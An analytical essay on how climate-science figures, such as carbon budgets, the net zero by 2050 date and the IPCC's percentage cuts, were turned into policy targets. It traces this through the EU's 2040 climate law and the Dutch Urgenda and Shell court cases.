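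The example ignores methane and the other gases, which could change the 2018 budget by 250 Gt in either direction. It also leaves out later removal of CO2 and treats the budget as known, although uncertainty about the climate's response alone could change it by 400 Gt either way.

The budget has also shrunk. Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions fall due to Iran war, renewables* (2026) reports the newest estimate, from November 2026, as 150 Gt for 1.5°C, but doesn't give the probability. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects total emissions of 43.3 Gt for 2026. At that level, the budget would last less than four years. To stay within it, emissions would have to fall in a straight line to zero in about seven years, or by a steady 29% a year instead of 8%.

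Published budgets vary, as is normal for a small difference between large, uncertain numbers. The same annual exercise gave 170 Gt a year earlier, according to UC Davis' *Fossil Fuel CO2 Emissions Hit Record High in 2025*. Climate Change Tracker's *Progress of Global Climate Change 2025* gives 130 Gt for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C. Pierre Friedlingstein, who leads the annual exercise, had by then called staying below that limit "no longer plausible".

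### What got lost in reporting

The IPCC kept most of its conditions where people were likely to look. Its short list of headline statements (IPCC, 2018) still includes the words "in model pathways" and both ranges. In the summary, Allen and colleagues picked out four example pathways and noted underneath that they "do not indicate requirements". But Rogelj and colleagues, who had been careful about the word "required", wrote at the front of the same chapter that limiting warming to 1.5°C "implies" reaching net zero CO2 around 2050. That word is reasonable for net zero itself but too strong for the date.

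Climate Analytics' *New pathways to 1.5°C* (2022) lists what people have based on the pathways: phase-out dates for coal and gas, 2030 targets, the Glasgow Climate Pact of 2021, legal judgments (a Dutch court ordered Shell to cut emissions by 45%) and the net zero targets of many countries and companies. At least four conditions were left out in the process.

"Around 2050", with half the scenarios outside 2045–2055, became "by 2050". The probability of meeting the temperature goal and the permitted overshoot were also dropped, so few people who quote the date know that the odds are roughly even. The Paris Agreement itself has no 2050 deadline. Its goal is to balance emissions and removals of greenhouse gases in the second half of the century.

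Parris and colleagues found that net zero initiatives regularly extend the target from CO2 to all greenhouse gases. This makes a big difference, because methane from cattle and rice and nitrous oxide from fertiliser are hard to eliminate. The IPCC's next assessment had 97 scenarios in the class corresponding to the earlier 53, and only 47 of the 97 reach net zero for all greenhouse gases, according to a table from The Transition Institute (2026). Climate Analytics puts the date for those 47 at around 2070–2075. In 2050, global greenhouse gas emissions in the 1.5°C pathways have fallen by 84%, according to Carbon Brief's *The IPCC's sixth assessment on how to tackle climate change*. A government that promises net zero for all gases by 2050 is therefore setting a date about twenty years earlier than in those scenarios. The 2018 figures don't justify the earlier date, though the government may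 have another good reason for it, such as that rich countries ought to go first.

Net zero by 2050 was a target for the whole world, but it became a goal for individual companies and cities. In the scenarios, the world reaches net zero while some sectors still emit CO2 and others remove it. Power stations get close to zero by mid-century, transport and industry still burn some fossil fuel, and in many scenarios land use absorbs more CO2 than it releases. The scenarios therefore don't imply that a cement maker and a forestry company must both reach net zero in the same year.

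The idea nevertheless spread quickly. Parris and colleagues found 25 initiatives for businesses and campaign groups associated with the UN's Race to Zero programme, the vast majority of which require members to commit to net zero by 2050 or sooner. They also cite a 2022 study by Hale and colleagues, who examined the climate plans of more than 4,000 national governments, companies, and regional and local governments and found that net zero targets covered about two-thirds of the world economy. Hale and colleagues also concluded that implementation was still at an early stage, so the two-thirds figure reflects promises more than changed behaviour.

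Descriptions of what happens "in these pathways" have become statements of what "must" happen. The French policy institute IDDRI, for example, writes that to reach net zero CO2 by 2050 and keep the 1.5°C goal, CO2 emissions "need to be cut by 48% by 2030". IDDRI states the goal, which many such statements omit, but the 48% summarizes a group of scenarios, some of which cut less. Climate Change Tracker states that to stop warming at around 1.5°C "we must yearly reduce CO2 emissions by 6 Gigatonnes". One can reconstruct this figure. If emissions start at 42 Gt and fall by 6 Gt every year, the remaining years add up to 126 Gt, just within a budget of 130 Gt. This calculation assumes that emissions fall by the same amount each year and that no CO2 is removed afterwards. If the early cuts were larger, later ones could be smaller.

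I doubt that many readers would notice when the meaning of such a number changes. dpa-AFX's *Weltweite CO2-Emissionen steigen* (2026) reports from the latest UN assessment of climate pledges that emissions would have to fall by 45% by 2035. The percentage is the same as in 2018, but it now covers all greenhouse gases instead of CO2 alone, is measured from 2025 instead of 2010, and applies to a scenario in which warming passes 1.5°C and is back at or below it by the end of the century.

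### The survey at COP26

The IPCC's sixth assessment provided a small test of what happens to a number like this when the science behind it changes. In 2021 its first part put net zero CO2 "around or after 2050" in the low-emission scenarios, and in 2022 the part on cutting emissions put it in the early 2050s for 1.5°C. Parris and colleagues surveyed people in climate politics between these two changes of wording, at the COP26 climate conference in Glasgow in November 2021, to find out whether they would accept a later date.

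The survey received 426 responses from negotiators and observers, a response rate of 90%. On the key question, respondents placed themselves on a scale from 1 (policy goals that stay fixed) to 7 (goals that change with new information). The stable side, 1 to 3, was chosen by 66.5% of respondents, while 12% chose the neutral 4 and 22% chose 5 or more. The mean was 2.91, and the most common answer in every group was 1. Negotiators and people from developing countries gave most of the answers at the flexible end.

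The researchers also interviewed 11 people, all of whom wanted a long-term target fixed at 2050. They were happy to adjust short-term targets, but would move the 2050 date only to an earlier year. One recalled that the Paris Agreement refers to the second half of the century and that "we have worked quite hard on fixing that at 2050".

The researchers never asked respondents whether they would accept a date later than 2050, because they worried that the question would start rumours. Instead, they asked about stable and flexible goals in general and used an example to prime respondents to think of net zero by 2050. Priming is a known source of bias. Someone who ticked 1 may have been thinking of the 1.5°C limit, or may just dislike governments that keep changing their plans. The interviews suggest that some of those who ticked a higher number were thinking only of short-term targets. Parris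 and colleagues report that the question sometimes confused or angered people. They take this as a sign of how attached people were to the date, but confusion could equally mean that respondents did not understand the question.

The sample is another weakness. The researchers approached whoever was available on the sidelines of the meeting, and Europeans were over-represented, as they were at the conference itself. However, the result held across professions and regions. I think the survey is decent evidence that people at climate conferences prefer to keep long-term goals unchanged, and weaker evidence about 2050 in particular. The interviews address 2050 more directly, but there were only 11.

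### Whether a political target is less valid

Parris and colleagues conclude that net zero by 2050 is no longer a science-based target but a political and cultural one, which they consider "no less valid". Scientific evidence is only one input to public decisions, in health policy as much as in climate policy. Companies need a target that stays fixed long enough to justify investing in a steelworks or a power line. If new research puts the date a little later, Parris and colleagues argue, governments can keep 2050 and treat the difference as a safety margin. This could lead to another round of the political calibration between modellers and policymakers that produced the 1.5°C scenarios.

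Much of this seems right. A date that thousands of organisations have adopted is a useful focal point, as Jaeger and Jaeger argued 2°C is.

The sixth assessment allows net zero to come somewhat later only if emissions fall rapidly in the near term, a condition that Parris and colleagues found on page 478 of the full report and not in its summary. As the 8% path in the example shows, deep early cuts leave more of the budget for later. Those cuts have not happened. Emissions were about 42 Gt in 2017 and will be about 43 Gt this year, so whatever safety margin there was has gone. The interviewees said they would move the date if it had to be earlier. On a budget of 150 Gt, it would have to be much earlier, or they would have to accept a larger overshoot. Because people value the target for staying fixed, they have little occasion to discuss which to choose.

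Parris and colleagues suggest that the IPCC could word its findings to support the 2050 goal. That would make campaigning easier, but the IPCC's usefulness depends on its reporting whatever date the scenarios show, whether earlier or later than 2050. Governments can adopt 2050 on their own authority and give their own reasons, including fairness, the needs of investors and the value of a shared deadline. Critics can then dispute those reasons without having to attack the climate models.

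## Writing a scenario result into law: the EU's 2040 target

The European Union's 2040 climate target shows how lawmakers use a scenario result, because both the scientists' method and the final law are public. The European Climate Law of 2021 committed the EU to cutting greenhouse gas emissions by at least 55% from 1990 levels by 2030 and to reaching net zero by 2050. It also called for a 2040 target and set up an Advisory Board of scientists. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, had to take the Board's advice into account. One of the Board's fifteen members is Joeri Rogelj, the first-named author of the IPCC chapter behind the 2050 date.

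In *Scientific advice for the determination of an EU-wide 2040 climate target* (2023), the European Scientific Advisory Board on Climate Change recommended that the EU emit no more than 11 to 14 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases, measured in CO2 equivalent, between 2030 and 2050. Staying within that budget, according to the Board, requires cutting emissions by 90 to 95% by 2040. The law that followed in 2026 requires a 90% cut, of which up to five percentage points may come from emission cuts in other countries.

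### How 1,124 scenarios became five

The Board asked modelling teams for scenarios in October 2022 and then narrowed them down.

| Test | Scenarios left |
|---|---|
| None | 1,124 |
| Usable data | 1,062 |
| Realistic figures for 2019 and plausible changes by 2030 | 492 |
| At least an even chance of 1.5°C in 2100, with no or limited overshoot | 86 |
| Enough detail on the EU, and in line with its 2030 and 2050 targets | 63 |
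| No high concern about feasibility | 36 |
| Limited environmental risk | 7 |
| Limited technological challenge | 5 |

The German broadcaster DW correctly reported that just five scenarios had passed, but more than a thousand of the others had been excluded before the last three tests. The Board had also invited scenarios of current policies, which were not designed to limit warming to 1.5°C.

The first feasibility test used six limits. For example, it removed scenarios in which the EU captures more than 500 million tonnes (Mt) of CO2 a year, or cuts its energy use by more than 20% in the 2020s. The 36 scenarios that passed cut emissions by 83 to 96% by 2040.

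The Board then applied stricter limits. The environmental limits for 2050 were 425 Mt of captured CO2 a year, 400 Mt absorbed by forests and soils, and 9 exajoules of bioenergy (energy from plants and waste). Seven scenarios stayed within all three and cut emissions by 88 to 95%. The technological limits covered the solar, wind and hydrogen capacity the EU could build by 2030. The two scenarios with the deepest cuts, 94 to 95%, slightly exceeded the solar limit of 900 gigawatts (GW). The other five cut emissions by 88 to 92%.

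All seven scenarios came from one model, REMIND, in runs that capped bioenergy at 7.5 exajoules, so they were certain to pass the 9-exajoule test. The Board had a sensible reason to look for newer scenarios, because several in the first batch assumed steep cuts from 2020 that had not happened. But the 88–92% range reflects only one model's results under one set of constraints. Counting similar scenarios as independent evidence is therefore a bigger problem here than in the IPCC's set.

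### From 88–92% to 90–95%

The Board then moved both ends of the range, raising the top to 95% on the condition that the EU overcomes the difficulties of building renewable energy fast enough. The two scenarios at the top of the range need less than 950 GW of solar power by 2030, while continued growth at the past rate of 25% a year would have led to 1,245 GW.

The Board raised the lower end of its range for reasons of fairness. It considered several ways of dividing the global carbon budget for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C, which is 500 Gt of CO2 from 2020. Equal shares per person gave the EU the most, at up to 27 Gt. Methods that counted past emissions or ability to pay gave it less, in some cases less than zero, which means the EU had already used up its share. With other greenhouse gases included, the largest share was 40 Gt for 2020–2050. In the scenario with a 95% cut,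 the EU emits 52 Gt on the same basis.

Even the deepest cut the Board thought feasible was therefore less than the EU's fair share. The Board concluded that the EU should cut its own emissions by at least 90% and also help to reduce emissions elsewhere. This shortfall is a good argument for going above 88%, but not for choosing 90% in particular, since a cut of 89% or 91% would also fall short. Four of the five scenarios reach 90%, so the Board had grounds for thinking it achievable.

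The percentage also depends on which emissions it covers. The Board included flights and shipping between EU countries. The same scenarios, with the same physical emissions, give a range of about 91 to 96% if all international transport is excluded and about 88 to 92% if all of it is included.

### The Commission's choice and the bargaining

The European Commission's *Securing our future* (2024) compared three options for the 2040 target. The first, a cut of up to 80%, would roughly follow a straight line from the 2030 target to net zero in 2050. The second was a cut of 85 to 90%, and the Commission estimated that extending existing policies would achieve 88%. The Commission preferred the third, a cut of 90 to 95%, because it had the lowest total emissions and reduced fuel imports fastest, while costing about the same overall as the second, except for energy-intensive industries.

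The Commission then recommended 90%, the only value in both the second and third options. négaWatt's *2040 choosing ambition resilience and savings*, a note by a campaign group, welcomes the number but places it at the lower end of the scientific advice. It also argues that some of the Commission's recommendations depart from the findings of its own assessment.

The total emissions behind the percentage matter more for the climate. Suppose emissions fall in a straight line from 45% of the 1990 level in 2030 to a share x in 2040, and then in another straight line to zero in 2050. The total, measured in years of 1990 emissions, is

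10 × (0.45 + x) / 2 + 10 × x / 2 = 2.25 + 10x

A 90% cut (x = 0.10) gives 3.25 years of 1990 emissions, a 95% cut gives 2.75, and an 85% cut gives 3.75. Real paths are not straight, though. Two of the Board's illustrative pathways cut emissions by about 91% by 2040, but one emits 11.1 Gt over the two decades and the other 13.8 Gt, and a law that fixes only the 2040 percentage permits either.

The Commission's budget for its preferred option was 16 Gt, compared with the Board's 11 to 14 Gt. The gap may only reflect different accounting methods. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2024) converts methane and other gases into CO2 with newer factors than the Board used, and the two may also count different parts of international transport. With all international transport included, the Board's range is about 14 to 16.5 Gt.

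According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *2040 climate target*, the Commission formally proposed the target on 2 July 2025. The proposal kept the 90% figure but let international credits supply up to three percentage points from 2036. A credit certifies that someone has cut or removed a tonne of emissions in another country, and the buyer may count that tonne as its own. A month earlier, the European Scientific Advisory Board on Climate Change's *Scientific advice for amending the European Climate Law* (2025) advised against counting any credits towards the target. The Board feared that credits would divert investment from the EU's economy, and that some would pay for cuts that would have happened anyway.

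The member states' governments, meeting in the Council, raised the allowance to five points. On 13 November, the European Parliament adopted a position that Carbon Gap's *2040 target* describes as largely in line with the Council's, with added conditions on credit quality. The two institutions reached a deal on 9 December, and the law entered into force on 7 April 2026, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *The EU's 2040 climate target*.

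### The law beside the advice

The text is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/667* (2026), which amends the Climate Law.

| | Board's advice | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Net cut by 2040, from 1990 | 90–95% | 90% |
| Cut within the EU | 90–95% | 85% if the EU uses all the credits allowed |
| Emissions budget, 2030–2050 | 11–14 Gt | No figure |
| CO2 removal | Separate targets for emission cuts, permanent removal and temporary removal | One net target |
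| International transport | Flights and shipping within the EU | Whatever EU law regulates |

The amendment to the Climate Law kept the base year, the net accounting and the lower end of the range, but it contains no numerical budget. It replaced the paragraph of the old law that required the Commission to publish a budget. The amendment mentions a budget only in a recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that give a law's reasons.

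The law makes the 90% target binding on the Union as a whole but doesn't divide it among member states or companies. The Commission has to propose further laws that will divide the target and set rules on which credits qualify. It opened consultations on credits and national targets in February 2026.

The Board's figures all exclude credits. A domestic cut of 85% is smaller than the cut in any of the seven scenarios with limited environmental risk, and of the 36 scenarios, every one that cut emissions by less than 88% broke at least one of the environmental limits. By the formula above, lowering the domestic cut from 90% to 85% raises the EU's own emissions between 2030 and 2050 by about 15%. If the credits represent real and additional cuts, the world's emissions need not rise. But the Board wanted the EU to support cuts abroad on top of a 90% cut at home, to make up for taking more than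 its fair share, whereas the law lets cuts abroad replace part of the 90%.

The law requires the Commission to consider, in its reviews, letting member states use credits for up to 5% of their own targets after 2030. PubAffairs Bruxelles calls these credits "additional". If they come on top of those already allowed, the domestic cut could end up below 85%.

The law also adds a review clause. Every two years from 6 March 2027, the Commission must report on progress in the light of new science, technology and Europe's competitiveness. It may propose a different target, but it cannot change the number on its own, although it can do so for the AI Act's compute threshold.

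Among other reasons, the Commission may propose to adjust the 2040 target if forests and soils absorb much less CO2 than expected, by up to the size of the shortfall. In a scenario with a fixed budget, other sectors must cut more when the natural sink is weaker. Under the law, however, a shortfall must not come at the expense of other sectors, so more CO2 would stay in the air. This could easily matter, because the EU's land sink has shrunk by about a third over the last decade, according to the European Scientific Advisory Board on Climate Change.

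The Board responded to the December deal in *2040 climate target a key milestone*. It welcomed the 90% target but said the flexibilities went beyond its advice. Its chair, Ottmar Edenhofer, warned that credits could jeopardise net zero in 2050 by weakening emissions cuts within the EU.

### Bottom, middle or top of the range

A 90% target can be defended even though it is at the bottom of the advised range. It is the middle of the 88–92% range that passed every feasibility test, and the Board's three illustrative pathways all reach about 91%. It is also only two percentage points above what the Commission expected from existing policies. However, it leaves no room for exceptions, because any flexibility takes the result below the advised range.

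A legislature might choose the middle, 92 or 93%, as a margin in case some policies fail. It should then defend the number as a margin, because the scenarios give no specific reason to choose it. Five of the seven low-risk scenarios lie between 88 and 92% and the other two at 94 to 95%, so the exact midpoint falls between the two groups.

Fairness is a reason to choose the top of the 90–95% range, since a 95% cut leaves the smallest gap between what the EU emits and what it could claim as its share. The case for the top has also become stronger since 2023. In its 2025 advice, the Board found that the EU was installing wind and solar power at about the rate the 90–95% scenarios need, including those near the top. But sales of heat pumps and electric cars had slowed in some countries, and the Commission warned that a faster path could put more pressure on land and increase biomass use if new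 technologies arrive late.

A 90% target seems reasonable if the EU must meet it entirely through domestic cuts. Once lawmakers decided to allow five percentage points of credits, they would have needed a headline target of 95% to keep the domestic cut at 90%.

### Value judgements inside the filters

One objection to the method is that its filters contain value judgements that politicians are supposed to make. For example, the Board first set the hydrogen limit at 50 GW, but the five scenarios pass only if it rises to 100 GW, which matches an existing EU target. The Board did not relax the solar limit in the same way. Raising it by 50 GW would have allowed all seven scenarios to pass and made the feasible range 88–95% from the start. The limit on CO2 absorbed by land is also lower than several published estimates.

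The Board's filters did not include numerical limits for economic and social feasibility, because the Board had trouble identifying suitable ones. Yet the IPCC had found that the main obstacles in most scenarios are institutional and economic rather than technological or geophysical. Energy prices and industrial competitiveness, which no filter had tested, came up again in the negotiations and now take up much of the law's text. The law also postpones a carbon price on heating and road fuels by a year, to 2028.

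The European Scientific Advisory Board on Climate Change had answered the objection before it published any numbers. Its *Setting climate targets based on scientific evidence and EU values* (2023) calls value judgements unavoidable in setting climate targets, including in deciding what is feasible. It argues that these judgements should follow principles already in EU law, such as precaution, and that whoever makes them should acknowledge them openly. It also accepts that the Commission might apply the same values differently. In its June advice, the Board added that there is no "true" level at which using a technology becomes a risk.

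The Board published its limits and its reasons, so critics can check its work by changing a limit and seeing which scenarios pass. But a judgement stated in the advice can still be left out of the law. The Board set its minimum at 90% because of what the EU owes the rest of the world. The regulation mentions fairness between and within member states but not the EU's fair share of the global carbon budget.

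## Applying a global figure to one state or company

The EU's 2040 law sets a binding target for the Union as a whole and leaves for later how to divide that target among member states. Courts have had less room to postpone that question. When a campaign group sues a government or company for emitting too much, the judges have to decide how a percentage calculated for the world, or for a large group of countries, applies to that defendant.

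Two Dutch cases have so far had opposite outcomes. The foundation Urgenda sued the Dutch state, and three successive courts ordered the government to cut emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. Milieudefensie, the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth, sued Shell. A court ordered the company to cut its emissions by 45%, but a higher court overturned the order. Both percentages came from IPCC reports.

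The judges' reasons concern whether the figure applies to this party, how much experts agree on it, whether complying with it would have any effect, and whether a court has the authority to choose it.

### The range behind Urgenda

The 25% was the lower end of a range in the IPCC's 2007 report. A table in the volume on cutting emissions listed emissions cuts of 25 to 40% by 2020 for developed countries as a group. That range was for a greenhouse gas concentration of 450 ppm of CO2 equivalent, which the IPCC linked to 2°C of warming. For 550 ppm, the range was 10 to 30%.

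The chapter's table, which has no entry for the Netherlands, draws on studies that divided a global emissions path among regions under different rules. One rule moves all countries gradually towards equal emissions per person, and another brings countries in by stages as they get richer. The table leaves out the extreme cases, in which one group of countries makes all the cuts, and the chapter notes that the ranges do not imply political feasibility. The spread from 25 to 40% therefore largely reflects different views of what is fair.

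Ordering a cut at the lower end of the range lets a judge avoid deciding which rule is fairest, provided she accepts 450 ppm as the goal, because even the rules that were easiest on rich countries had them cutting by about 25%. The Dutch courts gave a different reason for choosing 25%. The District Court held in 2015 that the state would be acting unlawfully if it cut by less than the range, but that any cut beyond 25% was at the government's discretion.

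The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) agreed with the state that the 25 to 40% range was not a binding rule. The court based the state's duty on the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the rights to life and to private and family life, and obliges a state to take suitable measures against a real and immediate risk. To decide what was suitable, the judges looked at what governments and scientists widely accepted. Climate conferences from 2010 to 2015 had endorsed the range in their resolutions. The EU had said that a 30% cut was necessary. The Dutch environment minister had written in 2009 that 25 to 40% was needed to keep 2°C within reach. None of these statements was binding by itself, but the court treated them as "common ground" and used them to interpret the human rights articles.

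The government's own plans also counted against it. Until 2011 it had aimed for a 30% cut by 2020. It then lowered this to 20% as part of an EU target and promised faster cuts later, reaching 49% by 2030 and 95% by 2050. The appeal judges asked what the same trajectory would give for 2020, and the answer was 28%. A straight line through 49% and 95% gives 26%, which is still more than the court ordered. The Supreme Court held that the state had to explain why 20% was enough, which it had never done.

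The state also argued that the IPCC's next report, of 2013–14, had made the range out of date. The report's scenarios still led to 450 ppm, but 87% of them assumed later removal of CO2 from the air. The judges refused to rely on such removal because no technology could yet do it on a sufficient scale. They chose between scenarios on grounds of precaution, much as the EU's Advisory Board later did with its filters.

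According to International IDEA's *Urgenda Foundation v State of the Netherlands (Supreme Court, 2019)*, the Netherlands reached the 25% cut by the end of 2020 but then fell back below it, partly because emissions rose again after the Covid lockdowns. The court order had set a level only for the end of 2020. By the 2018 appeal, officials expected a cut of 23%, well above their earlier forecast, largely because a new calculation method had raised the estimate of 1990 emissions. With a higher baseline, the same emissions in 2020 count as a bigger cut.

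### The order against Shell

In May 2021 the District Court in The Hague ordered Shell to reduce its emissions by a net 45% from 2019 levels by the end of 2030. The order covered the company's own emissions (scope 1), those from the energy it buys (scope 2) and those of its suppliers and customers (scope 3). Most of an oil company's emissions are in scope 3, because customers burn what it sells.

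The source of the 45% came into question again when the Supreme Court heard the case on 22 May 2026. The IPCC's 2018 figure was a global median measured from 2010, whereas the order uses 2019 as its base year. If emissions rose by 10% between those years, a level 45% below 2010 would be 50% below 2019 (0.55 / 1.10 = 0.5). Moving the base year while keeping the percentage therefore made the order somewhat easier on Shell, but it also means that the IPCC's 2018 figure doesn't directly support the order's 45%. The IPCC's later figure of 48% is measured from 2019.

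By the time of that hearing, Shell had won on appeal. In November 2024, The Hague Court of Appeal accepted that Shell owes citizens a duty to limit its emissions, but could not establish that the duty required a cut of 45%, or any other percentage (*Hague court denies claim for reduction in Shell's CO2 emissions*). The court derived the duty from the human right to protection against dangerous climate change, which indirectly affects the care that Dutch law expects of companies.

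Milieudefensie took the case to the Supreme Court, whose judgment is expected in the first half of 2027. An advocate general normally advises the judges first. In Urgenda, Langemeijer and Wissink (2019) did so three months before the ruling, and the court followed their advice. The Supreme Court accepts the established facts and reviews how the lower court applied the law and whether its reasoning holds. Milieudefensie could therefore win there without immediately getting a percentage.

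### Whether the figure applies to this party

A figure for a group does not determine what each member must do. If two countries with equal emissions must cut their combined emissions by 25%, one can cut by 40% and the other by 10%. The Dutch state made this argument about the 2007 range, which applied to developed countries as a group.

The Dutch Supreme Court answered that the climate treaties make each country responsible for its own share. Countries may agree to pool their efforts, with some doing more and others less, but the state had not claimed any such agreement for the 25 to 40% range. The Netherlands also had high emissions per person, and the judges saw no reason why it should do less than the average developed country. The state had itself applied the range to the Netherlands when it adopted its 30% target.

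The judges in the Shell appeal did not accept a similar step from a global figure to one company. The New Law Journal (2024) quotes their conclusion that the 45% "does not apply to every country and every business sector individually". Airlines, steelworks and power stations cannot all cut emissions at the same speed. A uniform percentage can also discourage useful changes. If a company starts selling gas to a factory that used to burn only coal, the company's scope 3 emissions go up, although global emissions may go down.

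*Translating climate science into legal standards* (Dietz, Setzer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses the emissions path a model calculates for each sector as a benchmark for the companies in that sector. The Science Based Targets initiative has validated over 4,000 company targets this way. The paths come from the same integrated assessment models that produced the global figures.

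Dividing a sector's emissions among companies requires a further rule, just as dividing the world's emissions among countries does. Dietz and colleagues report the criticism that existing methods in effect base each company's share on its past emissions, so a company that polluted more may emit more in future. The scenario models calculate the cheapest distribution of cuts and don't determine who ought to pay for them. In Urgenda, the judges could take a rule from the climate treaties, under which rich countries act first and each country does its part, but no treaty divides emissions among oil companies.

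Milieudefensie's lawyers used guidelines written for businesses to argue how much Shell should have to cut its emissions. In *Pleitnota*, their written argument for the May hearing, Fruytier and Cox (2026) list the OECD's guidelines for multinationals, Race to Zero and several others, and point out that almost all of them use a cut of 45% or more by 2030 as a yardstick. The appeal judges had considered such guidelines in finding that Shell has a duty to reduce emissions. Fruytier and Cox argue that the judges should have used the same sources to decide how large the duty is, instead of suddenly requiring scientific consensus on a percentage.

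This seems a fair criticism of the judgment's structure, but it does less to justify the 45% figure. Many business guidelines took that figure from the IPCC's global median, so they show that it is widely used, but not that anyone has worked out what the figure should be for an oil company.

### How much agreement is enough

Milieudefensie presented the appeal judges with sector figures for cuts by 2030 of 28.5 to 51.7% for oil and 30.1 to 50.5% for gas. The judges found no "sufficiently unequivocal conclusion" in these figures.

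Dietz and colleagues think the judges could have made the lower percentages a minimum, as the courts did in Urgenda. The ranges are similar in relative width. The top of the Urgenda range is 1.6 times the bottom, compared with about 1.8 times for oil and 1.7 for gas. If a range of 25 to 40% is precise enough for a court order, it's hard to see why the oil and gas ranges are not.

Governments, including the one being sued, had endorsed the 25 to 40% range for years, whereas the oil and gas figures were evidence in a lawsuit. Dietz and colleagues concede that sector paths are less robust than global ones. Few models publish results by sector, and a wrong guess about one technology matters more for a single sector than for the whole economy, where errors partly cancel out. A commentary from the London School of Economics accepts that scientists are uncertain how to calculate and verify a company's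 target, but says this is no reason to doubt that emissions pathways can inform one. It adds that the oil and gas industry routinely uses the same framework to set targets.

Fruytier and Cox go further and argue that a court can choose a value within the range. In their view, the scenarios differ because modellers made different assumptions, for instance about how fast poor countries give up coal or how much CO2 people will remove later, and not because scientists disagree. Judges can assess these assumptions using legal principles. A scenario that makes smaller cuts to oil and gas by relying on unproven technology conflicts with the precautionary principle, and one that postpones action is unfair to younger generations. Once judges discount those scenarios, they say, the remaining ones point towards 45% or more. Even the most lenient scenarios require about 30%, so the answer lies between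 30 and 45%.

They support the lower figure with what they call a beer-mat calculation. Oil and gas cause 48% of the world's CO2 emissions and everything else causes 52%. If the total has to fall by 45% and everything else falls by a share y, the cut left for oil and gas is

x = (0.45 − 0.52y) / 0.48

With y at 60%, well above the average, x is 28.75%. The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on y:

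| Cut in all other emissions | Cut left for oil and gas |
|---|---|
| 45% | 45% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 60% | 29% |
| 70% | 18% |
| 80% | 7% |

Calling 30% an absolute minimum requires evidence that the other sectors can't cut emissions by much more than 60%. That is an empirical claim about coal, cement and forests, and the rough calculation includes no evidence for it. Milieudefensie's lawyers have better evidence in a set of scenarios that Shell's own expert, A. Hawkes, submitted. Joeri Rogelj, a member of the EU's Advisory Board, recalculated them for Milieudefensie, and the lowest results were about 30%.

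The bottom of a range is a minimum only for the scenarios it includes. One new study with a cut of 20% would lower it, just as extra runs of one model can shift a median. Fruytier and Cox are right that value judgements can narrow a range, since the EU's Advisory Board narrowed one this way. But the EU's legislature had set up the Board to give such advice and could still choose a different number, whereas a court's choice would bind Shell directly.

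The evidence is much stronger for a cut of some size than for any particular percentage. Every path in the case, including those from Shell's experts, showed a reduction. A court could reasonably conclude that a company in the sector may not plan to keep its emissions constant, and that it should have to justify any cut smaller than the range. The Dutch Supreme Court placed that burden on the state in 2019.

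Dietz and colleagues also suggest replacing the percentage with a price. In the cheapest solution that a model finds, the last tonne cut costs the same everywhere:

Cᵢ′(aᵢ) = p for every company i

Here aᵢ is the cut made by company i, Cᵢ is what that cut costs, and Cᵢ′ is the cost of one more tonne.

If one company could cut another tonne of emissions for 50 dollars while a second was paying 100, the same total cut would cost less if the first cut one more tonne and the second one fewer. A court could therefore ask whether a company has made every cut that costs less than a set price, p, per tonne. This rule might require a power company to cut by 60% and a cement maker by 15%, without the judges having to set a percentage for each sector.

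All the models produce a value for p, so its median is more robust than a sector path, but p still varies widely across scenarios. In 230 scenarios that keep warming below 2°C in 2100, the median for 2030 is 119 dollars per tonne, and the middle half of the scenarios runs from 46 to 197 dollars. Judges who could not choose between 28.5 and 51.7% would hardly find it easier to choose a value for p. They would also need to know what each possible cut costs the company, and the company has most of that information.

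### Whether compliance would have an effect

The Dutch state argued that its emissions were too small a part of the world's to matter. The Supreme Court replied that "no reduction is negligible", because every tonne the Netherlands does not emit leaves more of the carbon budget. It also rejected the argument that other countries were not doing their part, because every country could then argue the same.

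A seller of fuel is in a different position. If Shell stops selling 100 barrels of oil and competitors supply 80 of them, the world burns only 20 fewer. More generally, when competitors replace a share s of the sales Q that a company gives up, the real reduction is

Q × (1 − s)

The appeal judges pointed out that Shell could comply by no longer trading in fuels it buys from others. Other traders would take over that business, so emissions would not fall. Milieudefensie had also hoped that an order would influence other companies, but according to Norton Rose Fulbright, a law firm, the judges considered this effect too speculative.

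The argument is convincing for fuel that Shell resells. It is weaker for oil and gas that Shell produces, because a smaller supply raises the price and buyers then use a little less, which keeps s below 1. But Shell was free to choose how to comply with the order, so it could have chosen the method with the least effect. In Urgenda, the same freedom had made the order easier to defend, because the judges could leave the choice of measures to the government.

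Fruytier and Cox answer that an order would be effective because Shell's parent company decides what the whole group sells. That control shows that Shell can reduce the group's emissions, which is not in dispute, but not that the world's emissions would fall. Their stronger point is that oil and gas use has to shrink somehow, and that this can't happen without the large companies. If each seller may rely on the others to replace it, no seller ever has to start cutting its sales. The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning for states in 2019 and now has to decide whether companies may use it.

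### Whether a court may choose the number

Shell argues that lawmakers, not courts, should set limits on a company, according to Insurance Journal's *Shell in Top Dutch Court Fight Over Call to Slash Emissions* (2026). Fruytier and Cox reply that governments can hardly regulate multinationals effectively, and mention that Shell moved its head office from The Hague to London in 2022.

In Urgenda, the Supreme Court had accepted part of the argument Shell now makes. It held that a country's share of the effort is in principle a matter for government and parliament, and that judges may set a minimum only in clear-cut cases, where there is wide agreement on the least possible share. By this standard, judges may not work out a new figure themselves. The court also refused to dictate legislation, so it ordered a result and left the state to decide which laws would achieve it.

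The International Court of Justice used non-binding decisions in a similar way in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, which the UN General Assembly had requested. The Paris Agreement doesn't say which of its two temperature goals takes priority. Under the general rules for interpreting treaties, later agreement among the parties counts as evidence of what a treaty means. The judges therefore looked at what the parties had decided since, especially in Glasgow in 2021 and Dubai in 2023, where they resolved to pursue efforts towards 1.5°C. They concluded in paragraph 224 that 1.5°C is the "primary temperature goal".

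An advisory opinion is not binding, even on the governments that asked for it, but the treaties and customary law it interprets are. A national judge who reads them differently will probably have to explain why. Fruytier and Cox cite the opinion repeatedly. It can support their argument about the temperature but not about the percentage, because it doesn't divide the effort into shares. Under the opinion, each country's climate plan must make an adequate contribution to the goal, but the opinion doesn't specify how much is adequate.

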